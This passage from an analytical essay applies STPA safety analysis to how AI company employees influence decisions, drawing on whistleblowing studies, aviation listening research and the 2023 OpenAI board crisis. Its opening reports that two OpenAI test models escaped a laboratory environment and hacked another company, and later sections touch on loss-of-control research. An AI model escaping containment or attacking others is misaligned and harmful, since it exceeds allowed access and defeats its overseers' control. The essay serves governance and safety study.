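These steps all followed the letter, but there are several reasons to doubt that it caused them. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company. That incident could have led executives to slow down even without the letter.

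Amodei had also signed the letter. A chief executive who already wants to slow down may sign a petition and postpone a training run without either causing the other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary steps towards Amodei's own principles for legislation. According to InfoCom, he denied that a security incident was behind the six-week delay. If he is right, that explanation is weaker for Anthropic, but it is still unclear whether the letter contributed to the delay.

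xAI offers a rough comparison. Zvi noticed that it was conspicuously missing among the signers' employers, yet its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported a slowdown in September along with the others. So a company's head could change his public position without a large group of his own staff signing. He may still have been influenced by the signers elsewhere, and a public statement is much cheaper than a delayed model.

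The letter could plausibly have mattered. John Schulman, who signed it, said it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. An executive who fears being the only one to slow down has less to fear once senior people at rival companies have publicly backed preparations for pacing. This effect is hard to confirm because it could be real even if nobody mentioned the letter when announcing a delay.

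The analyst probably should not count OpenAI's September delay as a success for a petition. The Korea Times reported that the company held the model back because its researchers raised safety concerns. If assessing the model was part of those researchers' jobs, their concerns were formal feedback, and the process worked as intended.

A cautious analyst would write by default that a company's decision "followed" employee action. Writing "caused" requires evidence that the decision-makers had planned something else, and that staff pressure changed the plan when other events alone would not have. The evidence on Google's Maven decision comes reasonably close to this standard, but the evidence on the companies' steps after "Pacing the Frontier" does not.

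Famous cases also overstate how fast staff action works and how often it succeeds, because people remember the letters that brought quick, visible change. In June 2018, shortly after Google's decision, Amazon employees asked their chief executive to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon suspended police use of it two years later, in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the killing of George Floyd. The letter may have contributed, but an analyst who took Maven as typical would have expected an answer by the autumn of 2018.

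Even the successes may not last. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google promised after the protests not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

An analyst who collects past cases should therefore include letters that nobody answered. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that only a minimum delay is known. "Pacing the Frontier" should be recorded as "over four months". Leaving it out until the government decides would make the average delay look shorter than it is.

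### Comparing the delay with the pace of AI

Whether a delay is long depends on how quickly the process changes. If some quantity doubles every *D* days, then during a delay of *T* days it grows by a factor of

*2^(T/D)*

One candidate is the length of task that AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated that this length doubles about every four months (122 days). The table also shows a doubling time of seven months (213 days), which is close to the average between 2019 and 2025.

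| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 122 days | Growth if it doubles every 213 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days, about as long as the OpenAI crisis of 2023 | 1.03 times | 1.02 times |
| 180 days | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 730 days, about as long as Amazon's employees waited | 63 times | 11 times |

The pace of AI progress hardly matters for an action that takes five days. If the action takes six months, the models that staff complained about may no longer be the company's best by the end. If it takes two years, an agreement about the original model may barely apply to the current ones. The two-year figures also depend heavily on the doubling time, so an analyst should treat them as a warning rather than a forecast.

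The calculation uses task length to estimate how far the models may have advanced while staff and executives were deciding. Task length doesn't measure danger, so the hazard may not have grown by the same factor. A model that can work for twice as long may be no more dangerous if its safeguards have improved, and a small gain in one skill could make a weapon much easier to build.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a postponement matters. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At a doubling time of 122 days, task length would grow by about 27% in six weeks. That may be a lot for a company worried about its rivals, but the staff have only those six weeks to finish the work the delay was meant for. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if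 safety and security work fell behind.

Deadlines are often more useful than growth rates. A 14-day wait would leave enough time for a protest as fast as the one at OpenAI in 2023, but not for one as slow as the one over Maven, which took 58 days from the published letter to the decision. A wait of 60 to 90 days would just about cover those 58 days if staff had already noticed the problem and written their letter when the wait began. Anthropic's planned wait covers only the use of a new model in research on later ones, so it counts as time to stop a public release only if the company holds back the release as well.

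### Why strong pressure on old information overshoots

A late correction can cause harm of its own. Someone in a shower with a long pipe turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded when the hot water arrives. Employees could similarly cause an overcorrection if they keep pressing the company about a problem it has already fixed.

Let *x* be the gap between how cautious the company should be and how cautious it is. Suppose staff pressure closes the gap at a rate proportional to its size, but that the staff see the gap as it was *τ* months ago. Then

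*rate of change of x at time t = −K × x(t − τ)*

where *K* is the strength of the correction. A *K* of 0.1 a month means that staff pressure removes a tenth of the gap they see each month. In this equation the gap dies away only if

*K × τ < π/2, or about 1.57*

At the limit, the gap swings back and forth forever without growing or shrinking. A steady wave with frequency *ω* satisfies the equation only if *ω* = *K* and *ωτ* = π/2, which means the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. If *Kτ* exceeds π/2, each swing is bigger than the last.

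If staff have information that is six months old, *K* must stay below about 0.26 a month. Suppose the gap has been steady at 1 for some time when staff begin to push with a *K* of 0.5. They close the gap in two months, but they still see the old gap for another four and keep pushing. By the end of the sixth month the company is too cautious by 2, twice the original error, and later swings are larger. The company might be holding back a model that tests have shown to be safe, or keeping its security team busy with a fault that no longer exists.

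A *K* of 0.1 works much better. The gap shrinks to 0.4 after six months. The company later becomes slightly too cautious, by about a tenth of the original gap, and then settles. Employees can safely push harder if their information is more recent. Cutting the delay from six months to three doubles the limit on *K* to about 0.52.

This is only an illustration, because nobody can measure *K* for a group of employees. A letter is also a one-time action rather than a continuous correction, and executives may resist or change course on their own. The equation still gives a reason to check, before escalating, what the company has done since the last test or leak. Former employees need this check most, since their information is usually the oldest.

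Dulac and colleagues found a similar swing in a simple model of how NASA's safety efforts eroded before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Budget cuts and complacency reduced safety work, but accidents usually took years to follow, so managers gained false confidence that the cuts were harmless. Risk rose unnoticed and then fell, in repeated cycles. The researchers thought the model too simple to yield much detail, and it concerned managers rather than protesting staff. But it led them to recommend examining safety most carefully when a programme seems highly successful. At an AI company, that would mean checking whether the safeguards still work in a year when employees aren't writing protest letters.

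## Finding the ways employee influence can fail or do harm

Employees who push hard based on outdated information can make a company's decisions worse. They can also do harm by staying silent, speaking too late, or getting what they ask for. In the last two steps of STPA, the analyst looks for such cases one at a time, first identifying when an employee's action or inaction would be unsafe, and then why it might happen.

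### An invented release

In this invented example, a company with 2,000 staff plans to release a new model in 30 days, but its tests for biological weapons risk need another 50 days. Apart from the executives, the only people who know that the tests will not finish in time are the 12 evaluators who run them and 28 engineers preparing the launch. All 40 own shares, which they can sell two weeks after the launch. The board's safety committee can postpone any release, but it relies on executives to tell it how the tests are going.

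The analyst starts with a loss, a hazard and a constraint:

- Loss: people die or suffer serious injury.
- Hazard H1: the model is on public release before anyone knows whether it helps people make biological weapons.
- Constraint: the company must not release the model until the tests are complete and the committee has accepted the results.

One hazard turns out to be too few. Leveson and Thomas advise that an unsafe action with no matching hazard may mean that the analyst has missed a hazard. A leak could reveal how to steal the model, and a wave of resignations could leave nobody who understands its safeguards. Both would be dangerous even with the tests complete, so the analyst adds two hazards:

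- H2: outsiders have information that lets them steal the model or defeat its safeguards.
- H3: the company is running the model without enough people who understand its safeguards.

### Unsafe letters, resignations and leaks

Leveson and Thomas write every unsafe control action in five parts: who acts, the type of error (one of four), the action, the context and the hazard. One entry for the invented company would read: "Staff do not send a letter while the tests are unfinished and executives can still move the release date (H1)." The table uses a shorter version of this form.

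| Action | Not taken | Taken, and harmful | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Nobody writes to the executives or the committee while the tests are unfinished and the date can still move (H1) | Staff demand that the committee lift a postponement while the tests are unfinished (H1) | Staff send the letter after the model is on public release (H1) | Staff end their campaign when executives promise to finish the tests, before the release date has changed (H1) |
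| Resignation | Evaluators neither resign nor threaten to when executives have refused every other request and could not launch without them (H1) | Ten of the 12 evaluators leave when nobody else can finish the tests or check the safeguards (H1, H3) | An evaluator leaves before passing on a worrying result that only she has seen (H1) | Evaluators drop a threat to resign before the committee has seen the test results (H1) |
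| Leak | Nobody tells the press when everyone inside who could stop the release has refused to (H1) | A leaked test report shows how to get round the safeguards (H2) | The story appears the night before the launch, too late for anyone outside to act (H1) | The source stops sending documents before the journalist can confirm the claim (H1) |

A single letter, resignation or leak has no duration, and Leveson and Thomas mark the last column "not applicable" for actions without duration, such as switching off a computer. The entries in that column here describe things that last: a campaign, a standing threat and a series of documents.

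The "not taken" entry for leaks means only that silence would be dangerous in the conditions stated, and it is not advice to leak. The better remedy is usually to prevent those conditions, so that no employee has to choose between leaking and watching the release go ahead.

The table leaves out what staff believe, since beliefs are causes and belong in the loss scenarios.

For an aircraft's brakes, the analyst can reverse each entry to get a rule for the controller, such as "the brakes must come on during landing". This works badly for staff who act by choice. A rule like "staff must send a letter before the release" has little effect if nobody has a duty to organise the letter. The requirements therefore have to apply to people with assigned roles, and the loss scenarios help to show which people.

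### Why forty people might say nothing

Each evaluator might hear colleagues complain about the schedule, assume that one of them has told the committee, and say nothing. The engineers might also stay silent because they worry that objecting would keep them off the next project, and because a postponed launch would delay the sale of their shares. The committee would then hear no complaints, take this to mean that the tests are on schedule, and let the release go ahead.

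Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, cite earlier research in which people voiced about 44% of their safety concerns. If each of the 40 independently had a 44% chance of speaking up, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would be 0.56^40, or less than one in ten billion. People in one company are not independent, but the calculation suggests that the analyst should look for something that would silence all of them together, such as a gagging clause, a shared financial interest, or a shared belief that someone else has already reported the problem.

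A survey of technology workers also makes complete silence look unusual. Hunt and Ferrario (2022), in *A Review of How Whistleblowing is Studied in Software Engineering*, report the results of an online poll that Ipsos MORI ran in Britain in 2019. Of 1,010 respondents, 287 had witnessed decisions about a technology that could have bad consequences for people or society. They could give more than one answer about what they did next:

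| Action | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|
| Told a colleague | 51% |
| Told a manager or the human resources department | 47% |
| Reported to an outside body | 29% |
| Considered leaving the company | 28% |
| Left the company | 18% |
| Did nothing | 10% |

At these rates, about 19 of the 40 would tell a manager or human resources, and four would do nothing. The committee could still hear nothing, because the managers might not pass the message on.

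These workers are closer to AI evaluators than any other group in the studies discussed here, but the comparison is rough. The decisions they saw ranged from addictive design to skimped testing, and people may remember themselves as braver than they were. AI staff may also have more money at stake and stricter secrecy rules. Hunt and Ferrario describe one case that went much worse than the averages. At Volkswagen, nobody publicly raised concerns about software designed to mislead emissions tests until outside testers identified the problem in 2015. Hunt and Ferrario found only 60 relevant papers in the computing literature, and those often treat reporting as a matter of individual conscience. They think this view suits software badly because teams share the work and the responsibility. Shared responsibility could also lead each of 12 evaluators to leave a warning to someone else.

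### What employees who speak up can expect

Employees do expose serious wrongdoing, though usually someone else exposes it first. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media and regulators outside finance 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of the stock market, 7%.

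The 17% is a share of frauds that became public. It does not measure how many of the employees who knew about a fraud reported it, and nobody can count the frauds that stayed secret. Fraud also leaves records that an outsider can examine later, while an unfinished safety test may leave nothing for an auditor to notice. Employees might account for a larger share of the problems that become public at an AI company because fewer outsiders could find them.

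In 82% of the cases where employees gave their names, they reported being fired, leaving under duress, or having their duties significantly changed. Employees hid their identity in 37% or 45% of the employee cases (the manuscript gives both figures). The sample contained only 27 employee cases, so the 82% is based on fewer than 20 people.

*When whistleblower retaliation backfires* (Kenny and Gaffney, 2025) cites a much lower figure from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, which found in 2017 that about one worker in five who speaks out suffers some form of retaliation. The two figures are compatible, since most people who speak out at work are not exposing a large fraud under their own names. Martin adds that reprisals are more likely when the problem is serious and the person responsible is senior. An evaluator who tries to stop a launch that her chief executive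 wants probably faces a risk closer to that in the fraud cases.

Retaliation also affects people who never speak up. According to Martin, most colleagues who see a whistleblower suffer decide to keep quiet. He also warns that employers always give another reason for a reprisal, such as poor performance or a reorganisation that abolishes the whistleblower's unit. The analyst should ask the 40 what they think happened to the last person who objected, because they may be reacting to a reprisal that the company's records describe as a restructuring.

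Retaliation sometimes backfires. Kenny and Gaffney analysed three weeks in the case of Chris Smalls, who spoke out at an Amazon warehouse. A senior Amazon executive proposed to make him "the most interesting part of the story". The plan leaked, and public anger at it brought Smalls support and damaged the company's credibility. But this is a single case, chosen because the attack backfired. Kenny and Gaffney accept that most injustices do not backfire this way, so an employee planning to object cannot count on the same result.

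Financial rewards can encourage employees to report fraud. Under American law, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. In healthcare, where such rewards are more often available because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether the rewards had simply attracted false claims, and found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than elsewhere. They found no sign that the legal protection for employees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, had any effect.

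An evaluator who reports unfinished tests would usually receive no reward, and at the invented company a delay would cost her money. The study measured payments for speaking up, not payments that depend on silence, so it supports the financial part of the scenario only by analogy. It is still a good reason to record when each group can sell its shares.

### Why a letter might arrive after the release

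On day 5 an evaluator tells the head of deployment that the tests will overrun. He thinks this is a routine scheduling matter and replies, "Noted, thanks." She takes his reply to mean he will postpone the release. On day 29 she learns that he hasn't. The evaluators spend four days agreeing on a letter and send it on day 33, three days after the model's public release.

The head of deployment received accurate feedback and did nothing with it. Leveson and Thomas list this among the causes of a false process model and mention that people in organisations tend to disbelieve or ignore information they do not want to hear. The evaluator mistook a polite reply for agreement.

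The best evidence on warnings that fail comes from aviation accidents. Noort and colleagues coded 14,128 turns of flight crew conversation in cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone raised a safety concern in all but two of the accidents. They scored how others responded within the next three turns as −1 (rejecting the concern), 0 (ignoring it), 1 (agreeing) or 2 (acting at once).

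The average score was 0.89, so crews usually responded favourably, but responses differed greatly between accidents. In 33 of them, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns, and junior crew got poorer responses than captains. On Kalitta flight 808, the flight engineer warned twice that airspeed was too low while the rest of the crew searched for a strobe light on the ground, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

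Poor listening also went with less speaking up, although it explained only about 4% of the differences between transcripts. Junior crew also spoke up less at airlines from countries where people more readily accept inequalities of power. Employees at an AI company could similarly speak up less on a team whose leader doesn't invite objections, but the cockpit study cannot show how much less.

A favourable response did not always save the aircraft. In 82 accidents, the researchers found only effective listening. On SAS 751, the crew recognised that the engines were failing but could not fix the engines, which had ingested ice. Similarly, after a company publishes a model for anyone to download, executives may read the employees' letter carefully and fully agree with it, but have no way to get the copies back.

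Noort and colleagues checked the agreement between coders on only two transcripts. They also studied only accidents, so they cannot say how often speaking up prevents one. Later work partly fills that gap. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, examined 45 transcripts that included near misses as well as crashes. They concluded that good listeners act on a concern or try to make sense of it, while poor listeners dismiss it or make only a token response. A reply of "Noted, thanks" looks like a token response. Pandolfo (2025), in *Safety listening*, analysed 412 incidents and found that good listening helped crews regain an accurate understanding of their situation, which made the outcomes less severe.

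Speaking up was nearly universal in cockpits, but it probably won't be at an AI company. A captain who ignores a warning is likely to die with everyone else on board, and Noort and colleagues expected crews to speak up often for that reason. An AI executive's decision may instead hurt strangers months later. Employees who do speak up will probably still struggle to be heard, because even captains who shared the danger missed warnings from their juniors. Executives do have the advantage of weeks to answer rather than minutes.

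### Why departures might defeat a postponement

In a third scenario, an outside adviser tells the safety committee about the tests on day 12. The committee postpones the release by 20 days so that the evaluators can finish, but keeps the decision confidential until executives have told the company's largest customers. The evaluators hear nothing and conclude that nobody will act. On day 14, ten of the 12 resign, each expecting enough colleagues to stay and complete the work. The remaining two cannot finish the tests, executives argue that there is no longer any reason to wait, and the committee lets the release go ahead on the original date.

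The evaluators and the committee wanted the same thing, but their actions conflicted because the evaluators held false beliefs about the committee and about each other. In the British survey, 18% of the workers who had seen a worrying decision said they left their company. At that rate, about two of the 12 evaluators would leave. If ten left at once, something would probably have connected their decisions, perhaps a competitor's offer to hire the whole team. The analyst can ask about such offers before anyone leaves.

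### The letter that overturned a board's decision

Staff and a board can also want opposite things. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their formal authority, as the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, to dismiss Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. Staff threatened in a letter to move to Microsoft en masse unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, which helped to reverse the decision within days.

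The letter accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission, so some signers may have thought they were acting for safety. Many signers were also loyal to Altman, and his dismissal put at risk a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The signatures don't show which of these reasons mattered most to each signer.

On one reading, the letter harmed safety. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board power over the chief executive so that commercial pressure would not decide everything, and employees with a financial stake helped reverse the board's decision the first time it used that power against him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the letter helped reinstate an executive who had been distorting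 the feedback the board received. Jan Leike, who helped lead the company's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, six months after the letter, and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His resignation does not show that the letter was to blame, though.

On the other reading, the letter helped. The directors gave staff no specific safety reason for the dismissal. Emmett Shear, their interim chief executive, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A settlement at least kept the staff under a nonprofit board, whereas they might have built similar models at Microsoft without one.

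One weakness of the second reading is that the staff's own threat created much of the danger that the settlement avoided. WilmerHale's conclusion also settles less than it seems to, because OpenAI published only a summary and because a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it has a safety problem even if it has no concerns about a particular product. The first reading depends heavily on Toner's account, and she was a party to the dispute. The public evidence doesn't show whether Altman's return made OpenAI safer, but it does show that the board's authority to dismiss a chief executive was weaker in practice than on paper, which was itself a loss for anyone relying on that authority as a safeguard.

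An analyst can use the case without deciding whether the directors had good safety reasons in 2023. Either way, the list of unsafe control actions should include "staff threaten to leave unless the board reverses a decision that it made for good safety reasons".

### Requirements and their owners

One unsafe action in the table, ending a campaign once it wins a promise, can happen because the organisers think the promise has settled the matter. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw in how controllers make decisions. Controllers assume that an earlier action worked, especially when they have no feedback to the contrary. Another unsafe action, exposing security details in a leak, can happen because the employee knows which test result matters but not which paragraph would help an attacker.

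The table lists requirements for the invented company, based on these causes, the three scenarios and the conflict over a postponement. Each requirement has one owner, who is accountable if it isn't met.

| Unsafe action | Requirement | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Before each release, ask every evaluator in private whether the tests are complete, and treat a missing answer as "no" | Chair of the safety committee |
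| Letter after the release | Answer every safety report within five working days, naming an action or a reason for refusing; send unanswered reports to the committee and hold the release until it decides | Head of deployment |
| Departures that empty the safety team | Tell the evaluators about any decision on their tests within one day, and keep an outside team ready to finish the work | Chair of the safety committee |
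| Campaign that stops at a promise | Put every promise about testing in writing, with a date, and report to staff on that date whether the company kept it | Chief executive |
| Leak of security details | Keep a version of each test report that a regulator can read without learning how to defeat the safeguards, and tell staff how to send it | Head of security |
| Threat that overturns a safety postponement | Explain the reasons for any postponement to all staff within one day, and never tie share sales to a launch date | Chair of the board |

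The reply deadline would change the second scenario. The evaluator reports the problem on day 5, and the head of deployment has until day 12 to answer. "Noted, thanks" no longer counts as an answer, since it gives neither an action nor a reason. If he gives no proper answer, the report goes to the committee 18 days before the planned launch. Even if the committee took a week to decide, 11 days would remain.

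Asking the evaluators privately would address the belief that someone else has already spoken, but it would reduce fear only if the evaluators trust the committee to protect them. In an Australian study that Martin describes, whistleblowers found fewer than one in ten of their approaches to official bodies helpful. People with bad experiences may be more likely to join such a study, but an analyst still should not assume that a new channel will work just because it exists. The analyst can check by sending a harmless test report through it and seeing who replies and when.

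Every requirement also gives someone a new control action, which can itself be unsafe. Holding a release until the committee has dealt with a report is sensible for a new model, but if the release is an urgent repair to a safeguard that attackers are already bypassing, the hold leaves the public exposed for days. The analyst would have to put the hold through the third step as well, and might exempt urgent repairs, provided that someone other than the head of deployment decides what counts as urgent.

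## Deciding what to put on an AI governance diagram

An analyst who has worked out how staff action can fail or do harm still has to decide how much of it to show on the diagram. Board members, auditors and officials may see only the finished diagram, and they may assume every box on it is a safeguard.

### How published diagrams treat staff

Three recent papers apply Leveson's methods to AI. All of them include employees, but mostly in their assigned jobs.

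*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. The three controllers in the paper's main diagram are a safety and security oversight function, a software engineer and the AI agent. The diagram has no separate place for an engineer who thinks the company shouldn't use the agent at all.

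The longer list of 15 controllers in the paper's appendix includes "reporting employees", meaning anyone at the company who can report a model's worrying behaviour. They can use an internal chat channel or an anonymous one, and their reports go into the company's incident response. By Leveson and Thomas's tests, such a report is probably feedback, because the employee sets off an investigation without directing it. Calling these employees controllers was still useful because a controller needs feedback, which led the researchers to look for a channel that would tell employees what became of their reports. The public documents didn't specify one.

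Carlucci and colleagues, by contrast, use whistleblower accounts only to check their model of the company. They built the model from published safety frameworks and laws already in force, then compared it with whistleblower accounts and other evidence, marking each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. The results never change the model, so a whistleblower's account can help show that a safeguard doesn't work, but whistleblowing never becomes part of the control structure.

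They also found that the published documents name a senior safety officer who can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict a model already in use if confidence in it drops. The same officer makes scaling decisions, which can include restricting deployment, so the gap is a little narrower than it sounds. The researchers acknowledge that the company may also have given someone the power to pause without publishing the fact. But an analyst working from public documents can't tell where an arrow from an employee who wants a model withdrawn should point.

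In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues study a single loop in which people, perhaps employees of an AI service provider, control a system that contains AI. They sketch layers of managers and regulators above this loop but don't analyse them. They also don't ask whether a company should train or deploy a more capable model, so they have little reason to include staff who object to a release.

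Barrett and colleagues also leave out people who subvert control, whether inside or outside the system. A company might put a leaker in this group even if she was trying to expose the fact that executives had switched off a safeguard. An analyst who uses the category should say whose control the person subverted and whether that control was keeping anyone safe.

The closest precedent for drawing informal influence is a map of the organisations around Avola, a program that helps a Dutch municipality's caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) includes civil society organisations on this map, although they have no formal authority over the municipality and work by influencing people who do, such as policymakers and ombudsmen. Employees therefore shouldn't be left off a diagram just because they lack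 authority. But these organisations are standing bodies, unlike most groups of protesting staff.

### The case for drawing staff

The simplest argument for including staff is that they have changed decisions. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is hard to explain without them, although journalists and academics were also pressing the company. An arrow on the diagram shows only that a path of influence exists, so one well-documented case is enough to justify drawing it for a similar company. Such cases are few and famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often staff succeed.

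The other main argument is that leaving staff off a diagram hides missing feedback. The missing reply channel that Carlucci and colleagues found does not appear on a diagram with only three controllers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before many disasters, including the loss of *Challenger*, people knew about the risks and their organisations didn't act. They list cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions. If they are right, an analyst needs to see where a warning stopped, so the diagram has to include the people who gave it.

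The official reporting channel is largely enough for this purpose, so the argument supports drawing employees who file reports more than employees who sign letters. It supports drawing informal action mainly where official reports go to the person responsible for the problem, or to nobody. Employees often go to the press only after an official report has failed, so an arrow from staff to a newspaper is a reason to check the official channel too.

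### The case against

One objection to putting informal employee action on the diagram is that nobody can be held responsible for it. After an accident, an investigator can ask a safety officer why she approved a release, but can't reasonably ask forty engineers why they didn't write a letter that none of them had a duty to write. The best reply is that a named manager can be accountable for answering employees' reports on time, even though no one is accountable for deciding to send them.

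A box on the diagram can also create false assurance. The Dutch municipality's public register stated that officials had carried out two risk assessments of Avola, but gave no results. When de Troya and colleagues obtained one of the assessments, they found that officials had answered a question about error metrics by saying errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". They warn that merely declaring an assessment may give the public a false sense of security. A box labelled "employee concerns" could create the same false sense of security about an AI company. The analyst can write a warning on the arrow, where readers are less likely to miss it than in a legend. If the diagram will circulate as a slide with labels too small to read, it is better to leave the box off.

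Investors and journalists also influence AI developers, so the analyst needs a way to limit what goes on the diagram. One way is to remove a box and check whether any loss scenario or requirement disappears. If none does, the box can stay off. This test would keep Microsoft on a diagram of the week in 2023 when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, because Microsoft's job offers made the threat credible and the diagram couldn't explain what happened without them. It would exclude most journalists unless a particular leak scenario involved one.

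The hardest objection to answer is that a map of dissent could help suppress it. Suppose a diagram shows that a launch depends on three evaluators, and that they take their worries to one sympathetic board member. A hostile executive would learn whose access to cut and which board member to replace. The analyst can reduce the danger by drawing roles instead of people and leaving out private contacts. Carlucci and colleagues suggest protecting sensitive operational data in a similar way, by publishing summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence.

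However, labelling people by role gives them little anonymity in a small team, because "evaluator, biological weapons tests" may describe only three people. Executives may already know who the awkward employees are, but their successors could also learn this from a written map. The other objections mostly affect how an analyst draws staff, but this one can be a good reason to leave them out. The analyst should ask employees before putting them on a diagram that management will see, and should leave them off if the company has a record of punishing objectors.

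### Four solutions

| Solution | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Omit staff influence | A study of one technical loop, a test of the formal controls alone, or a case where drawing staff would expose them | Hides both warnings that go nowhere and threats that overturn good decisions |
| Show staff only as feedback | Staff want to inform, and the recipient has power to act | Misses pressure, including pressure for an unsafe release |
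| Keep separate diagrams of the designed and the actual structure | The analyst can interview staff, or is investigating past events | Takes twice the work, and the second diagram goes out of date quickly |
| Give staff formal powers | The analyst is advising a company or regulator that can change the rules | Powers can weaken over time, and most staff still won't have them |

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows why drawing two diagrams can be worth the effort. Leveson and Thomas explain that the designed structure had two air traffic controllers on duty and an airline that trained its pilots to obey the aircraft's collision-avoidance system if it contradicted the controllers. In practice, the Swiss control centre had for some time used only one controller at night, and the airline had not been giving that training. An analyst comparing diagrams of the designed and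 actual structures would have seen that the second lacked one controller and the arrow for the pilot training.

For an AI company, the first diagram would be based on its published framework and the law. The second would be based on interviews, logs and records of past disputes, and only this one would show informal influence. Separating them keeps a petition from looking like an official safeguard. Carlucci and colleagues note that public documents describe work as people imagine it rather than as they do it, so an outsider may be able to draw only the first diagram with any confidence.

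The fourth solution is to change the company rather than the diagram, by adding a right to stop work. This could fill the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found if the rules specify what stops, how soon, who can restart it and what protects the person who used the right. The right can be narrow, such as a power to hold a public release until the safety committee meets. Kroll and colleagues favour senior safety roles and incentives for "curmudgeons", people who criticise relentlessly. Such incentives might make an evaluator more willing to use the right.

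A formal power still needs maintenance. NASA set up an independent technical authority after losing *Columbia*, and Leveson and Thomas report that a government audit office later documented the authority's decline. They say such independence commonly works well at first and then erodes through a series of small decisions.

Two diagrams work best for most analyses of a whole company because they show staff influence without presenting it as a company safeguard. If the second diagram shows that an important safeguard depends on staff protest, the analyst should recommend a formal power to replace the protest.

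### Does informal influence earn safety credit?

Under a cautious rule, an analyst may draw informal influence but should give it no safety credit, meaning that the argument that the system is safe enough should not rely on it. To apply the rule, the analyst deletes every informal arrow and checks whether the remaining controls still prevent the hazard. If they don't, the company needs another control, no matter how likely its staff are to protest.

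An example with invented figures shows what the rule guards against. Suppose a company's formal controls let through one in 100 reckless releases. The company argues that staff would stop half of those, reducing the rate to one in 200. But the secrecy that misled the safety committee may also have kept staff from knowing about the problem. If staff stop only one in ten of the releases that get past the committee, the rate is about one in 111, and four-fifths of the improvement the company claimed is unfounded.

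Engineers have often made this mistake with hardware, assuming that redundant parts would fail independently. Leveson and Thomas mention the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon well, whose redundant units shared a flaw that could disable them together. *Challenger*'s designers made the same assumption about its O-rings. Tests disproved it years before the fatal flight, but nobody updated the database at the centre where managers made the launch decision.

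A company might also count employee protest as a safeguard because protest worked somewhere else. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well on a military tanker, even though the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. The OpenAI staff's success in 2023 is similarly weak evidence of what a dozen evaluators could achieve at another company.

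The rule may seem too strict, because safety arguments often rely on people. Airlines count on pilots to respond to alarms, for example. But pilots have a duty to respond, and airlines train and test them. Staff action can earn credit on similar terms, as these cases show:

- An open letter earns none, because nobody has to write it or act on it.
- A hotline can earn credit for what the company does with a report once it arrives, which an auditor can test. It earns none for the hope that somebody will call.
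- Asking every evaluator privately before a release can earn credit if a missing answer counts as "no", because silence then holds the release.
- A right to stop work can earn credit once drills or real use show that employees invoke it and that the work actually stops.

The rule should apply only to the help that staff might give. The analyst still has to include the harm they might cause, such as overturning a justified postponement by threatening to resign. This asymmetry is deliberate, like the handbook's practice of listing an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists elsewhere.

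If the rule excludes staff influence from every safety argument, managers may see little reason to protect that influence. An analyst can address this by listing protection from retaliation as a separate requirement. Staff may still catch a problem that every formal control has missed, although the company must not rely on this.

### Lines, labels and delays

De Troya and colleagues use the usual downward and upward arrows and add sideways lines for flows of information. The scheme below extends these conventions to staff, and the delays in it are invented.

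| Line | Meaning | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Solid, downward | A binding instruction | "Safety committee postpones release: 1–7 days" |
| Solid, upward | Feedback through an assigned channel | "Evaluators report test results: 1–3 days" |
| Dashed, from the side | Informal influence on a decision | "Engineers threaten to resign: 2–8 weeks, no safety credit" |
| Dotted | A channel that a document promises but nobody has confirmed | "Company replies to anonymous reports: monthly, unconfirmed" |

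Drawing the dashed line from the side avoids suggesting that the engineers rank above the executives or merely report to them. A label such as "staff accountability" is too vague to show who does what. The diagram also needs a date, and the analyst should keep a list of the evidence for each arrow.

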